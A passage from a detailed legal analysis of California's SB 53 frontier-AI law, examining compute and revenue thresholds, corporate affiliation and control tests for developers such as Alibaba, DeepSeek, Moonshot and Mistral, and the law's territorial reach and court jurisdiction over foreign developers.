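If the compute threshold were lowered to 10^25 operations, Alibaba would very likely be a frontier developer. Qwen4-Max would cross that threshold with only 23.5 trillion training tokens, not much more than Qwen-2.5 72B apparently used. Epoch estimates that ByteDance and Mistral had already passed that level by mid-2025. Only the Legislature could lower the threshold.

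### Which company trained the model

SB 53 applies to the person who "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The law treats each company in a corporate group as a separate person, and Alibaba's group has many companies. The listed parent, Alibaba Group Holding Limited, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The significant subsidiaries in its annual report include holding companies, a treasury center in Hong Kong and two software companies that serve Taobao and Tmall, but Alibaba describes none of them as a developer of AI models.

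Two Chinese companies in the cloud business are plausible candidates. One is Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd., a variable interest entity, which means that Alibaba controls it by contract instead of owning it. Chinese citizens own it through a chain of other entities because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses. The other is Hangzhou AliCloud Apsara Information Technology Co., Ltd., the Alibaba subsidiary that is party to those contracts.

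The person who "trained" the model most naturally means the company whose engineers ran the training. The words "initiated the training of" are probably meant to cover unfinished runs, but a lawyer for the state could also use them against a parent company that ordered and paid for a run.

The revenue test gives the same result whichever company it was. Alibaba's contracts let it choose who votes the owners' shares in the cloud company and who appoints its directors, and they transfer substantially all of the company's profits to Alibaba. These terms almost certainly amount to control, which makes the cloud company an affiliate, so the group's $148.4 billion in revenue counts toward its total.

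Which company counts as the developer matters for the duties, because SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's but doesn't make affiliates responsible for the developer's framework. If the Hangzhou subsidiary trained the model, it must publish the framework. The state would presumably accept one in the group's name, so the distinction would matter mainly if nobody published a framework and the Attorney General had to decide whom to sue.

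A group might also try to divide the training between companies. One company could spend 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and a sister company 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The compute count includes later training by the developer but, unlike the revenue test, doesn't mention affiliates, so the group could argue that neither company had reached 10^26. A court would probably reject this argument, because the finished model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train and the companies would have had no evident reason to divide the work except to stay under the threshold.

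Renting computers in a third country doesn't change who the developer is. If the Hangzhou subsidiary rents chips in a Malaysian data center and its engineers run the training from China, the subsidiary has trained the model. The data center's owner supplies machines and electricity, but it doesn't design the model, choose the data or start the run. The answer is less clear if Alibaba hires a Malaysian firm whose own engineers do the training to Alibaba's specifications. The firm would then have trained the model and Alibaba would have initiated the training, so both might be frontier developers.

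### What Alibaba would owe

If Qwen4-Max did take more than 10^26 operations, contrary to the best estimate, Alibaba's revenue would have made the company a large frontier developer as soon as training began. On the literal reading, it would have had to publish a framework before the November launch. The framework would have had to cover the chance that the model could help someone make a chemical weapon. That question is a practical one because, according to 凤凰网, the model worked by itself for 48 hours, screening 2.7 million candidate molecules in a project that produced a new coolant.

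The transparency report would have been due by the day Alibaba deployed the model. Stan reports that a limited preview opened on November 11, five days before the general launch. The deadline would have been November 11 if the preview was for ordinary customers, which would make it a deployment, or November 16 if Alibaba gave people access mainly to evaluate the model. Alibaba also plans to release smaller Qwen4 models for anyone to download, but these would need their own reports only if they were also frontier models.

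Alibaba would have to send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. According to 凤凰网, Qwen4-Max has already optimized the systems it runs on, cutting its data-labeling costs by 10 percent. Alibaba would also have to report incidents, avoid misleading statements and protect whistleblowers.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would hardly trouble Alibaba, which takes in that much revenue in about three and a half minutes. Alibaba warns in its annual report that the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, which would be more than $10 billion. The report's summary of foreign regulations that could significantly affect the group covers the European act but not SB 53. Alibaba may have left out the California law because it concluded that the law doesn't apply to it, but the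 small penalty would also be reason enough.

### Offices, cloud services and users in California

Alibaba does most of its business in China, but its annual report lists offices and data centers in the United States, without breaking them down by state. Its cloud business opened a data center in Silicon Valley in 2015, so its commercial connection with California is at least a decade old. The parent's shares trade in New York, which ties the group to the United States but not specifically to California.

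Developers can buy access to Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's QwenCloud service for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, or use it in apps such as Qwen Studio and Qoder. Anyone in California who signs up is a user in the sense that several law firms thought important. The launch reports don't give user numbers by state, but Alibaba should be able to estimate them from its billing records because it has kept the model's weights closed. It released the weights of earlier Qwen flagships, so people could run those models on their own machines without Alibaba knowing where they were. Closed weights also let Alibaba refuse Californian customers.

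These ties would make it difficult for Alibaba to deny a connection to California. But SB 53 puts the framework duty on the company that trained the model, which may not be the group company that rents out servers or sells Qwen subscriptions in the state. If the company that did the training is in Hangzhou and has no American staff or customers of its own, it could argue that the California business belongs to its affiliates. The argument would be weaker if the same company also ran QwenCloud and contracted directly with Californian users.

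## DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral: when the revenue of owners and investors is added

Alibaba's revenue exceeds SB 53's $500 million threshold whichever company in the group trained the model. Younger AI developers earn much less, so whether they exceed it can depend on who controls them, because the test also counts affiliates' revenue. DeepSeek would very probably have to include the revenue of High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund firm that shares its founder. Moonshot and Mistral probably wouldn't have to include the revenue of their large corporate investors. State-owned developers are the hardest case. The revenue test matters only for a developer that has trained a frontier model, and by Epoch AI's estimates none of these firms had done so by mid-2025.

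### Adding up the group

Adding the affiliates' revenue to the developer's takes four steps:

1. Start with the company that trained the model and take its gross revenue for the preceding calendar year.
2. Go up to whoever controls that company, and to whoever controls the controller, until nobody is left above.
3. Go down to every company that the developer controls.
4. Go sideways to the other companies that each controller controls, then add up all the revenues, leaving out sales within the group.

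An owner's revenue counts in full if the owner controls the developer, and otherwise doesn't count. A parent with 60 percent of the developer's shares therefore adds all of the parent's revenue, while an investor with 20 percent and no control adds nothing. Money that investors pay for new shares isn't revenue, so a developer can raise billions of dollars without getting any closer to the threshold.

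SB 53 doesn't specify the date on which two companies must be affiliates. Suppose a group with $2 billion in revenue buys a small developer in March 2027. The definition refers to the revenue that the developer and "its affiliates" had in the preceding year, and the natural reading is that this means the 2026 revenue of its current affiliates. The developer would then become a large developer on the day of the purchase.

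### What "control" means

SB 53 defines "affiliate" but not "control", so a court would look for a definition elsewhere. The table compares four possible definitions. Its last two columns show how each would apply to an investor that has 40 percent of the votes and can replace the management, and to a company that runs another entirely by contract.

| Definition | What amounts to control | 40 percent holder | Contract only |
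|---|---|---|---|
| California Corporations Code, section 160(a) | Power to direct management and policies | Yes | Yes |
| The same code, section 160(b), for certain mergers and asset sales | More than half of the voting power | No | No |
| Federal securities regulations, Rule 405 | Power to direct management and policies, through votes, contract or otherwise | Yes | Yes |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | A majority of the votes, control over the election of most directors, or a controlling influence over management | Yes | Yes |

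A court would most likely adopt the broad test, under which control is the "power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company. SB 53's definition of an affiliate closely follows the one in Rule 405, including the phrase "one or more intermediaries", and lawyers have read that wording together with the broad meaning of control for decades. Section 160(b) also supports the broad test, because it shows that the Legislature writes a majority-vote test when it wants one. A developer could reply that these definitions govern only their own statutes, and that a law with civil penalties should have a clear line. That argument has some merit, but an owner could easily avoid a line at 50 percent of the votes by holding 49 percent and a contract that gives it control.

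Under the broad test, a person controls a company if they have the power to direct it, whether or not they use that power. A founder who owns most of two companies therefore controls both, even if the founder leaves one of them entirely to its managers.

The broad test also settles most cases of control by contract, including the usual Chinese arrangement, which Alibaba uses for its cloud company. It sensibly treats the group that runs the company as the controller. A test based on share ownership would leave out that group and instead treat the Chinese citizens who hold the shares as the controllers, which would bring in their other businesses.

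A cloud provider that supplies all of a developer's computing power under an ordinary commercial contract has a great deal of leverage, but it normally can't appoint the developer's chief executive or set its budget. Courts would probably require some power of that kind before treating a supplier as a controller.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer. The Chinese company registry recorded a new shareholder in DeepSeek in November 2026. Liang still owns about 67.42 percent of the company, directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is just above the two-thirds of votes that Chinese company law requires for the biggest decisions, such as amending the articles or merging.

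The new shareholder is a partnership through which 31 outside investors put money into DeepSeek. These investors get most of the partnership's economic benefit, but its general partner, a company 99 percent owned by Liang, makes its decisions. Liang may therefore control more than 67.42 percent of DeepSeek's votes.

The outside investors hold far too little of DeepSeek to control it. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan in each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At the reported valuations, that bought less than 4 percent of the company. State-owned investors supplied 2 percent of the money in the first round and about 27 percent in the second, giving them roughly 5 percent of DeepSeek. On these figures, neither Tencent's revenue nor that of China's state-owned companies would count toward DeepSeek's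 total.

If Liang can direct High-Flyer's management as well as DeepSeek's, the two companies are under common control and their revenues are added together, even though neither owns the other. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek founder’s High-Flyer ranks among China’s top hedge-fund firms* describes High-Flyer as "co-owned" by Liang, which leaves open whether another owner could block Liang's decisions. But Liang founded the firm, and the financial press treats it as Liang's.

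For 2025, nearly all of that total came from High-Flyer. DeepSeek earned about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. That puts its 2025 revenue at about $7 million. High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan and returned 56.6 percent on average in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom*. FX Leaders' *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng’s Hedge Fund Soars 57% in 2025* estimates that this could have brought in over $700 million in fees.

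The estimate is plausible. Funds that grew from 45 billion to 70 billion yuan gained about 25 billion. At 20 percent, a common rate for hedge funds, the performance fee would be 5 billion yuan, or about $700 million. But the estimate assumes that all the money belonged to paying clients. 徐's *从梁文锋到王琛* notes that High-Flyer stopped raising money from outsiders in 2021, and that people in the industry have long believed a large share of the money in its funds is its own. Fees that High-Flyer pays itself are sales within the group. If more than about 30 percent of the money was its own, fees from outsiders would have left the combined total below $500 million.

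However, High-Flyer would also have earned investment gains on its own money. On 30 percent of the funds, those gains would have been about 7.5 billion yuan, or more than $1 billion. If SB 53's "gross revenues" include investment gains, as the tax definition in California's climate rules does, the total exceeds the threshold no matter how the money was divided. If they don't, the answer depends on figures that High-Flyer doesn't publish.

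The position for 2027 looks quite different, because that year's test uses revenue from 2026. All nine High-Flyer funds listed on a Chinese data site lost more than 20 percent in July, and eight were down for the year, according to 李 (2026), *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%*. Without a recovery, those funds would earn little or nothing in performance fees.

DeepSeek's own sales rose fast, reaching an annualized $1 billion by September 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. That figure projects a short period over twelve months, whereas SB 53 counts what a company earned in the calendar year. If DeepSeek had earned at that rate from the start of August to the end of December, its 2026 revenue would be about $487 million, or $13 million short of the threshold. High-Flyer could make up the difference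 with a 1 percent management fee on about 9 billion yuan of clients' money, an eighth of the 70 billion it reportedly managed in January. If DeepSeek's sales kept growing through the autumn, it could cross the threshold without High-Flyer.

### Minority investors in Moonshot and Mistral

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has a much larger corporate investor than DeepSeek does. Alibaba acquired about 36 percent of Moonshot for roughly $800 million in the year to March 2024. Moonshot has since raised more money, which will have reduced that share unless Alibaba bought enough new stock to maintain it. If Alibaba controlled Moonshot, Alibaba's revenue would make Moonshot a large developer regardless of Moonshot's own revenue.

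Moonshot's valuation, $30 billion in June 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*), doesn't show how much it earns. DeepSeek, for example, was worth about $59 billion at the time, after a year in which it sold only about $7 million of services.

A 36 percent stake can amount to control if the other shareholders are scattered and rarely vote together. For its own purposes, the federal Investment Company Act presumes control above 25 percent of the votes, though a company can rebut the presumption. SB 53 contains no such presumption, so the Attorney General would need evidence that Alibaba has actual power over Moonshot, such as a right to choose most of its directors or dismiss its chief executive. Moonshot's models compete directly with Alibaba's Qwen, which suggests that Alibaba doesn't set Moonshot's strategy, but a controller may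 let two of its companies compete.

Several minority investors could also control a developer together. If Alibaba and Tencent, another investor in Moonshot, had agreed to vote together and held enough combined votes to control it, a court could treat both as controllers and count both groups' revenue. Investors who merely want similar things don't have joint control.

Mistral, the French developer, is an easier case. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for about 11 percent of the company. ASML's finance chief also joined Mistral's strategic committee, in what ASML called an advisory role. Someone who can only advise may influence a board but has no power to direct it. American securities lawyers often look more closely at an investor that has both a 10 percent stake and a board seat, but the two alone rarely prove control.

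Investors often also have vetoes over matters such as a sale of the company or an issue of new shares. These vetoes protect the value of the investment but don't let the investor run the business. A veto over the annual budget or the choice of chief executive would be much stronger evidence of control, because management would need the investor's consent to keep running the company.

ASML's sales were €32.7 billion in 2025, so Mistral would be far above the $500 million threshold if ASML were found to control it. Press reports in February 2026 put Mistral's own annualized revenue at more than $400 million after very rapid growth, so its actual revenue for 2025 must have been much lower. It would therefore have been a large developer in 2026 only if ASML's revenue were counted. For 2027, ASML's revenue may not matter, since continued growth could take Mistral past $500 million by itself.

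### A developer owned by a government

The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an agency of the government of Abu Dhabi. The institute is mainly a research body, and its government funding probably isn't revenue. But the emirate also owns ADNOC, which sells tens of billions of dollars of oil and gas a year. If the institute trained a frontier model, its status as a large developer could depend on whether ADNOC's sales were counted with its own revenue.

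One objection is that a government isn't a "person". SB 53 doesn't define the word, and other laws differ on whether it includes governments. The federal Securities Act and California's securities law expressly include them. In *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a foreign government was a "person" entitled to sue under American antitrust law. But in *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act. The court was partly concerned about the public functions and finances of California's own agencies, so the decision is weaker authority on foreign governments.

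SB 53's wording may make the objection irrelevant. An affiliate must be a person "under common control with" the developer, but the definition doesn't require the common controller to be a person. ADNOC is a company, so it is plainly a person. If Abu Dhabi's government controls both ADNOC and the institute, they are under common control whether or not the government is a person. The government's status would matter only in deciding whether its own income, such as taxes, counts.

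Read literally, this would group a national laboratory with its country's railways, banks and power stations. American merger rules avoid that result because they don't treat a foreign government as an entity for this purpose, so two companies with the same state owner don't automatically belong to one group. A California court might set a similar limit and count only the research council and the other businesses it runs. But the Legislature wanted the heavier duties to fall on well-resourced developers, and a laboratory backed by an oil-rich government is well-resourced. Counting ADNOC is the better reading of the text, but this conclusion is less certain than those for the other three ownership patterns.

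The problem arises only when the developer itself earns little. China Telecom, a state-owned company that trains its own language models, has revenue of more than 500 billion yuan a year. It exceeds the threshold even without counting the revenue of China's other state-owned companies.

### A developer with $90 million in revenue

Suppose a foreign developer has trained a frontier model and had $90 million in revenue last year. It owns 80 percent of a software company with $20 million in revenue. A media group has 38 percent of the developer's votes, and a shareholders' agreement lets the group appoint and dismiss the developer's chief executive and approve its budget. The media group had $260 million in revenue and controls a retailer that had $150 million.

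| Company | Revenue | Counted if the media group lacks control | Counted if it has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| Software company | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Media group | $260 million | – | $260 million |
| Retailer | $150 million | – | $150 million |
| Total | | $110 million | $520 million |

Under a majority-vote test, the media group doesn't control the developer, so the developer's total revenue is $110 million and it has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer. Under the broad test, the group's power to choose the chief executive and approve the budget almost certainly amounts to control. The total is then $520 million, and the developer must publish a framework.

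Whether the developer is large depends here on the shareholders' agreement, which outsiders may never see. Sales within the group can also change the answer. If $25 million of the developer's revenue came from the retailer, the combined total would fall to $495 million, and the developer would not be large even with the media group included.

### From $100 million to $500 million

SB 53 originally had no revenue test. The draft of early July 2025 applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to one of the draft's findings, this threshold covered only well-resourced developers, who were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models.

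Senator Wiener then agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million. In its July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the threshold was meant to spare smaller start-ups and that the figure came from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published that month. The amendments that added the threshold also deleted the finding about ample resources. They counted only the developer's own revenue, so DeepSeek would have fallen below the threshold however much High-Flyer earned.

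The amendments of September 5 raised the threshold to $500 million and counted affiliates' revenue toward it. Neither change could hurt an independent start-up, but for a small developer in a rich group, counting affiliates' revenue could outweigh the higher threshold. The July version would not have covered the $90 million developer in the example, whoever controlled it, but the final version does if the media group controls it.

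The September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the higher threshold among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The definition it gives includes affiliates, but the analysis doesn't explain why the Legislature added them or what "control" means.

Governor Newsom's working group on frontier models had advised against this kind of test in June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called generic thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable". They wrote that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, giving DeepSeek as the example. They also warned that such thresholds could catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the latter problem by applying the revenue test only to developers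 that have passed the compute threshold.

Three business groups objected to the revenue test, quoting the working group's example of DeepSeek. They wrote that SB 53 covered powerful models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. That was no longer accurate, because the September amendments had also created a lower tier of duties for smaller frontier developers. The groups also left out some advice in the working group's report that was more favorable to the bill. Bommasani and colleagues recommended choosing a threshold that matches the law's purpose, and accepted that a revenue test may be appropriate for protecting start-ups.

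The California Legislature adopted that purpose in its findings, where it sought to warn the public about the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded much of the critics' point, finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

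This answer is reasonable for a company that is both small and behind the frontier, but less convincing for the kind of company the critics had in mind, one with low sales and a frontier model. Revenue is a poor measure of what such a company can afford, because investors often pay for its training long before customers do. DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan (over $20 billion) in 2026, after a year with about $7 million in sales. An independent developer with those finances could easily pay for a safety framework, but SB 53 wouldn't require one until the year after its sales passed $500 million.

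Bommasani and colleagues also wanted thresholds that outsiders can check, and warned that companies may decide a law doesn't cover them if nobody else can tell. Counting affiliates' revenue makes checking harder, because it depends on private share registers and voting agreements as well as revenue figures. New York's law requires developers to disclose their owners, but SB 53 doesn't, so California's Attorney General may have to investigate who owns a foreign developer to find out whether it needs a framework.

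## A developer with no sales in California: limits in state law and court jurisdiction

Suppose a firm trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in its own data center and earned $12 billion last year, all of it in its home country. It has no office, staff or customers in California, and its app accepts only people with a domestic phone number. The firm passes both the compute and revenue thresholds, so on a literal reading of SB 53 it must publish a frontier AI framework. To have the firm fined, the Attorney General would have to show that the Legislature meant the act to cover such a firm and that a California court has power over it. The firm would probably win on both points.

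Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, comes close to this profile. It develops the GigaChat models, mainly for Russian users, and its revenue is far above $500 million. In April 2022 the United States imposed full blocking sanctions on it, which barred Americans from nearly all dealings with the bank. But its GigaChat models may all fall below the compute threshold. Sberbank has also posted the weights of some models for anyone to download, while the invented firm has released nothing outside its home market. And unlike the invented firm, which is private, Sberbank is just over half owned by the Russian state, so a lawsuit would raise questions of sovereign immunity.

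### California's presumption against extraterritoriality

California's courts have presumed since at least 1916 that the Legislature doesn't intend a statute to govern events outside the state. In that year's *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury*, a state commission had awarded compensation to a fisherman injured in Alaska while working for a California company. The California Supreme Court annulled the award because nothing in the compensation act suggested that it covered injuries elsewhere. The presumption concerns the Legislature's intent, not its power. A court can find an intent to reach events outside the state in a statute's clear words, or infer it from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

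The presumption made no difference in the California Supreme Court's *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (1999). Investors accused Diamond Multimedia, a San Jose company, and its executives of inflating its share price with false statements. They sued under a law that makes market manipulation unlawful "in this state". The company argued that only people who had traded the shares in California could recover their losses. The court held, by five votes to two, that buyers and sellers anywhere could sue, because "in this state" referred to where the manipulation happened, which the investors alleged was California. Adobe had urged the court to apply the presumption to the provision on damages, but the court declined because the conduct that created the liability was local.

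Part of that reasoning helps the state, because the court refused to add a territorial limit that the Legislature had left out of the damages provision. But the law already prohibited only conduct in California, so the court didn't have to decide whether a statute with no territorial limit applies to conduct abroad.

In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), the California Supreme Court considered whether the state's overtime law covers nonresidents who work in California. Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona trained customers for Oracle, a software company then headquartered in California. They worked in many states, including 74, 110 and 20 days respectively in California, and sued for unpaid overtime. The court held that the law protected them for the full days and weeks they had worked in California.

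For the weeks they worked entirely in other states, the instructors relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices. They argued that Oracle had violated it by breaking the federal overtime statute. The court found nothing in the law's text or history suggesting that it applies outside California, so it applied the presumption "in full force" and rejected the claim.

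The only relevant event in California that the instructors could point to was Oracle's decision, made mainly at its headquarters there, that they weren't entitled to overtime. The California Supreme Court said that adopting a mistaken policy was not unlawful in itself, and that Oracle could break the law only by failing to pay overtime when it was due. The court left open whether the claim might succeed if Oracle had paid, or underpaid, the wages in California.

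### Where a failure to publish takes place

*Sullivan* suggests a method for SB 53, which is to identify the act or omission that breaks the law and then ask where it happened. For the framework duty, the omission is the developer's failure to publish its framework on its website, so it doesn't matter where the directors decided not to publish.

It is harder to say where a failure to publish a web page takes place than where a failure to pay wages does. The firm would say that the omission took place in its home country, where its staff run the website and would have posted the framework. The state would say that it took place in California, where the people SB 53 is meant to inform can't read the framework. The firm's answer is more convincing because it identifies a single place, where the firm would actually have acted. The state's approach would place the same omission everywhere with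 an internet connection, since people in Texas and Japan can't read the framework either.

The state has a better argument about documents that a developer must send to a particular office. In *United States v. Lombardo* (1916), a criminal case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a failure to file a statement with an immigration official in Washington, D.C., took place in that city, not where the defendant lived. SB 53's incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is in California, so by analogy a failure to send them happens in California. The analogy is weaker for the framework, which a developer doesn't file with anyone. The argument also assumes what the state has to prove, since no document is due in California unless the act covers the firm.

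The law more clearly favors the firm on the duty to follow a framework. If engineers skip a promised test or leave model weights unprotected, the breach happens where they work. The ban on misleading statements could apply more easily in California. In *Diamond Multimedia*, the court wrote that a person makes a statement in the state by making it there or by willfully disseminating it there. A misleading press release sent to reporters in Los Angeles would probably qualify, but a post in the firm's own language on a website for customers in its home country probably wouldn't.

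### The arguments for and against coverage

The act's unqualified wording gives the state only limited support, because broad wording can establish who a law covers without establishing where it applies. In *Sullivan*, the overtime law's references to "any work" and "any employee" included people from other states who worked in California. But the Unfair Competition Law's definition, which covers "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", did not extend to work done elsewhere. SB 53's liberal-construction clause has the same limitation.

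The state's best argument rests on the act's purpose and subject matter, which the presumption allows a court to consider. While unpaid work in Colorado harms a worker there, a model trained abroad could help someone release a pathogen that kills Californians, even if its developer has never sold anything in the state. That developer's framework would serve the act's purpose as well as a Californian developer's. A court could accept this argument without departing from either precedent.

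However, many foreign activities can harm Californians, including careless banking and poor disease control, so the presumption would rarely apply if possible harm were enough to overcome it. SB 53's duties also apply before any harm occurs. They govern how a developer documents and manages its work, and the hypothetical firm does all of that work abroad.

SB 53 neither limits its reach to California nor expressly extends it beyond the state. The Legislature has done both in other laws. The training-data law covers only AI systems available to Californians, and the workers' compensation law now expressly covers some people hired in California and injured elsewhere. The lack of a territorial clause in SB 53 therefore does not show that the Legislature wanted worldwide coverage. Morrison Foerster inferred from the missing restriction that the act may apply extraterritorially, but the presumption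 against extraterritoriality favors the opposite inference. The act's redaction rules also suggest that the drafters had American firms in mind.

Two other points in *Sullivan* help the firm. The court said it would avoid a reading that raised serious constitutional questions if the text reasonably allowed another, and whether California can regulate wholly foreign conduct is such a question. The court also said that California's interest in an out-of-state company's pay stubs might not justify applying its law over the conflicting law of the company's home state. A framework, like a pay stub, is a document whose contents California prescribes, although preventing a catastrophe is a much stronger reason to prescribe them.

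The case against coverage is stronger, though a court could reasonably disagree. The state needs some positive sign that the Legislature meant to regulate developers with no connection to California, and its only substantial one is an inference from the act's purpose. The Legislature could largely settle this point by adding "wherever located" to the definition of a frontier developer, but that would not settle whether a court could hear the case.

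### A court's power over the firm

Whether a law applies to a company and whether a court has personal jurisdiction over it are separate questions. California courts had jurisdiction over Oracle because its headquarters were in the state, but Oracle still defeated the claim for overtime worked elsewhere because the statute didn't apply. Conversely, if the Legislature added "wherever located" to SB 53, the law's text would cover the invented firm, but a California court might still have to dismiss the Attorney General's lawsuit for lack of personal jurisdiction.

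California courts can exercise jurisdiction as far as the federal Constitution's due process guarantee permits. General jurisdiction lets a court hear any claim against a company, wherever the events took place, but only if the company is "essentially at home" in the state. A corporation is normally at home both in the state where it was incorporated and in the state where it has its principal place of business.

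The U.S. Supreme Court applied that rule to a foreign company in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014). Residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military government kidnap, torture and kill workers. They argued that California courts had jurisdiction because Daimler's American subsidiary sold large numbers of Mercedes-Benz cars in the state. The Court held that Daimler wasn't at home in California even if all of the subsidiary's business there counted as Daimler's. By the same reasoning, neither the invented firm nor Alibaba is at home in California.

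The Attorney General would therefore need specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with what the company does in the state. The Ninth Circuit's *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025) sets out three conditions. The company must have deliberately directed its activities at the state or done business there, the claim must arise out of or relate to those activities, and jurisdiction must be reasonable. The plaintiff has to prove the first two, and the company then has to make a compelling case that jurisdiction would be unreasonable.

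In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state's courts can have jurisdiction over a company when a claim is related to its business in the state, even if that business didn't cause the claim. People injured in Montana and Minnesota had sued Ford in their home states. Ford argued that its business there hadn't caused the claims, because it had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere. The Court found the claims sufficiently related to Ford's business in both states because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models there.

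*Briskin* concerned online conduct. A Californian used an iPhone to buy athletic wear from an online shop whose payments were processed by Shopify, a Canadian company. The buyer alleged that Shopify secretly installed tracking software on the phone, collected personal data and sold profiles built from it. Shopify conceded that it could tell the phone was in California. It argued that it hadn't aimed its conduct at the state, because it operated across the country and only 8 percent of its merchants were Californian.

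Ten of the eleven judges agreed that the case could proceed in California. The majority overruled earlier decisions that required a company to treat the state differently from other places. It was enough that Shopify's contacts with California were its own choice and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous". But the Ninth Circuit kept its older rule that a website doesn't create jurisdiction merely because people in a state can view it.

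That ruling would help California against a foreign developer with many Californian users, but the invented firm has none. The Attorney General could argue that the firm's conduct has effects in the state, but that theory requires an intentional act expressly aimed at California. Declining to post a document on its home-country website isn't aimed at California. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court also held that the plaintiff can't be the only link between the defendant and the state. Here California would be the plaintiff, and its wish to see the framework would be the only link.

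*Briskin* doesn't settle the question of jurisdiction, even for developers with Californian users. The Attorney General would probably sue in a state court, which can find the ruling persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. Freshfields' *If You’re Everywhere, Can You Be Sued Anywhere?* (2026) contrasts *Briskin* with *Hasson v. FullStory* (2024), in which the Third Circuit found no jurisdiction in Pennsylvania over Papa Johns for using tracking code on its website. The plaintiff there hadn't alleged that the company knew a user was in Pennsylvania before sending the code, so the cases differ on their facts as well as their reasoning. Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review a related dispute about virtual contacts in a lawsuit brought by the state of Vermont.

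### Adding links to California one at a time

The hypothetical firm's position changes if it gains a link to California. Each row of the table covers one link on its own.

| Link added | Effect under SB 53 | Could a California court hear a claim about the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that Californians can download from another company's site | Some basis for requiring a transparency report | Probably not |
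| Paid interface open to Californians, none of whom has signed up | Better basis for a transparency report | Doubtful |
| Regular Californian customers for the frontier model | Transparency report very probably due, framework probably due | Probably |
| Californian office that trains or tests the frontier model | Framework probably due; whistleblower rules protect the relevant staff | Probably |
| Californian subsidiary | Depends on what the subsidiary does | Only if its business is connected with the model and counts as the developer's |

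Suppose first that the firm uploads its model weights to a hosting site in New York, and some Californians download them. The closest precedent is the California Supreme Court's *Pavlovich v. Superior Court (DVD Copy Control Assn., Inc.)* (2002), about a Texan accused of posting software online that could decrypt DVDs. The court held, by four votes to three, that California lacked jurisdiction over him, even if he should have known that the software could harm industries concentrated in the state. Posting model weights online for anyone to download for free is quite similar.

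The state could compare the weights to goods that a manufacturer sells through distributors. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Audi AG v. L.W* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court declined in January 2026 to review a California ruling that allowed a product-liability suit against Germany's Audi because it had put its product into the "stream of commerce". The foundation, an advocacy group, had supported Audi. The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the ruling in place but doesn't endorse its reasoning. The comparison is also imperfect because a carmaker earns money from its distribution network, while the developer gives its weights away. In *Briskin*, the Ninth Circuit discussed a case about sales through Amazon in which the court required the seller to have some control over where its products ended up. A developer that posts its weights without restriction has almost no control over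 where they end up.

If a Californian removed the model's safeguards and injured someone, the developer might not escape jurisdiction by blaming the user. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Samsung v. Peters* (2026) describes how a Minnesota court claimed jurisdiction over Samsung for an injury that a third party caused by "jailbreaking" its product. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review that case too. The case is more useful to an injured person than to an Attorney General suing over a missing framework, though it might support a claim that the developer failed to report the incident.

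A paid interface gives the developer more control, because the developer can refuse customers by location. If it opens the service to Californians, there is good reason to treat the model as available in California under SB 53, which strengthens the case for a transparency report. But a sign-up page that no Californian has used is a weak basis for jurisdiction. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies the Scope of Personal Jurisdiction over E-Commerce Company* (2025) reported a month after *Briskin* that federal courts were already recognizing the ruling's apparent breadth, but *Briskin* involved a buyer in California.

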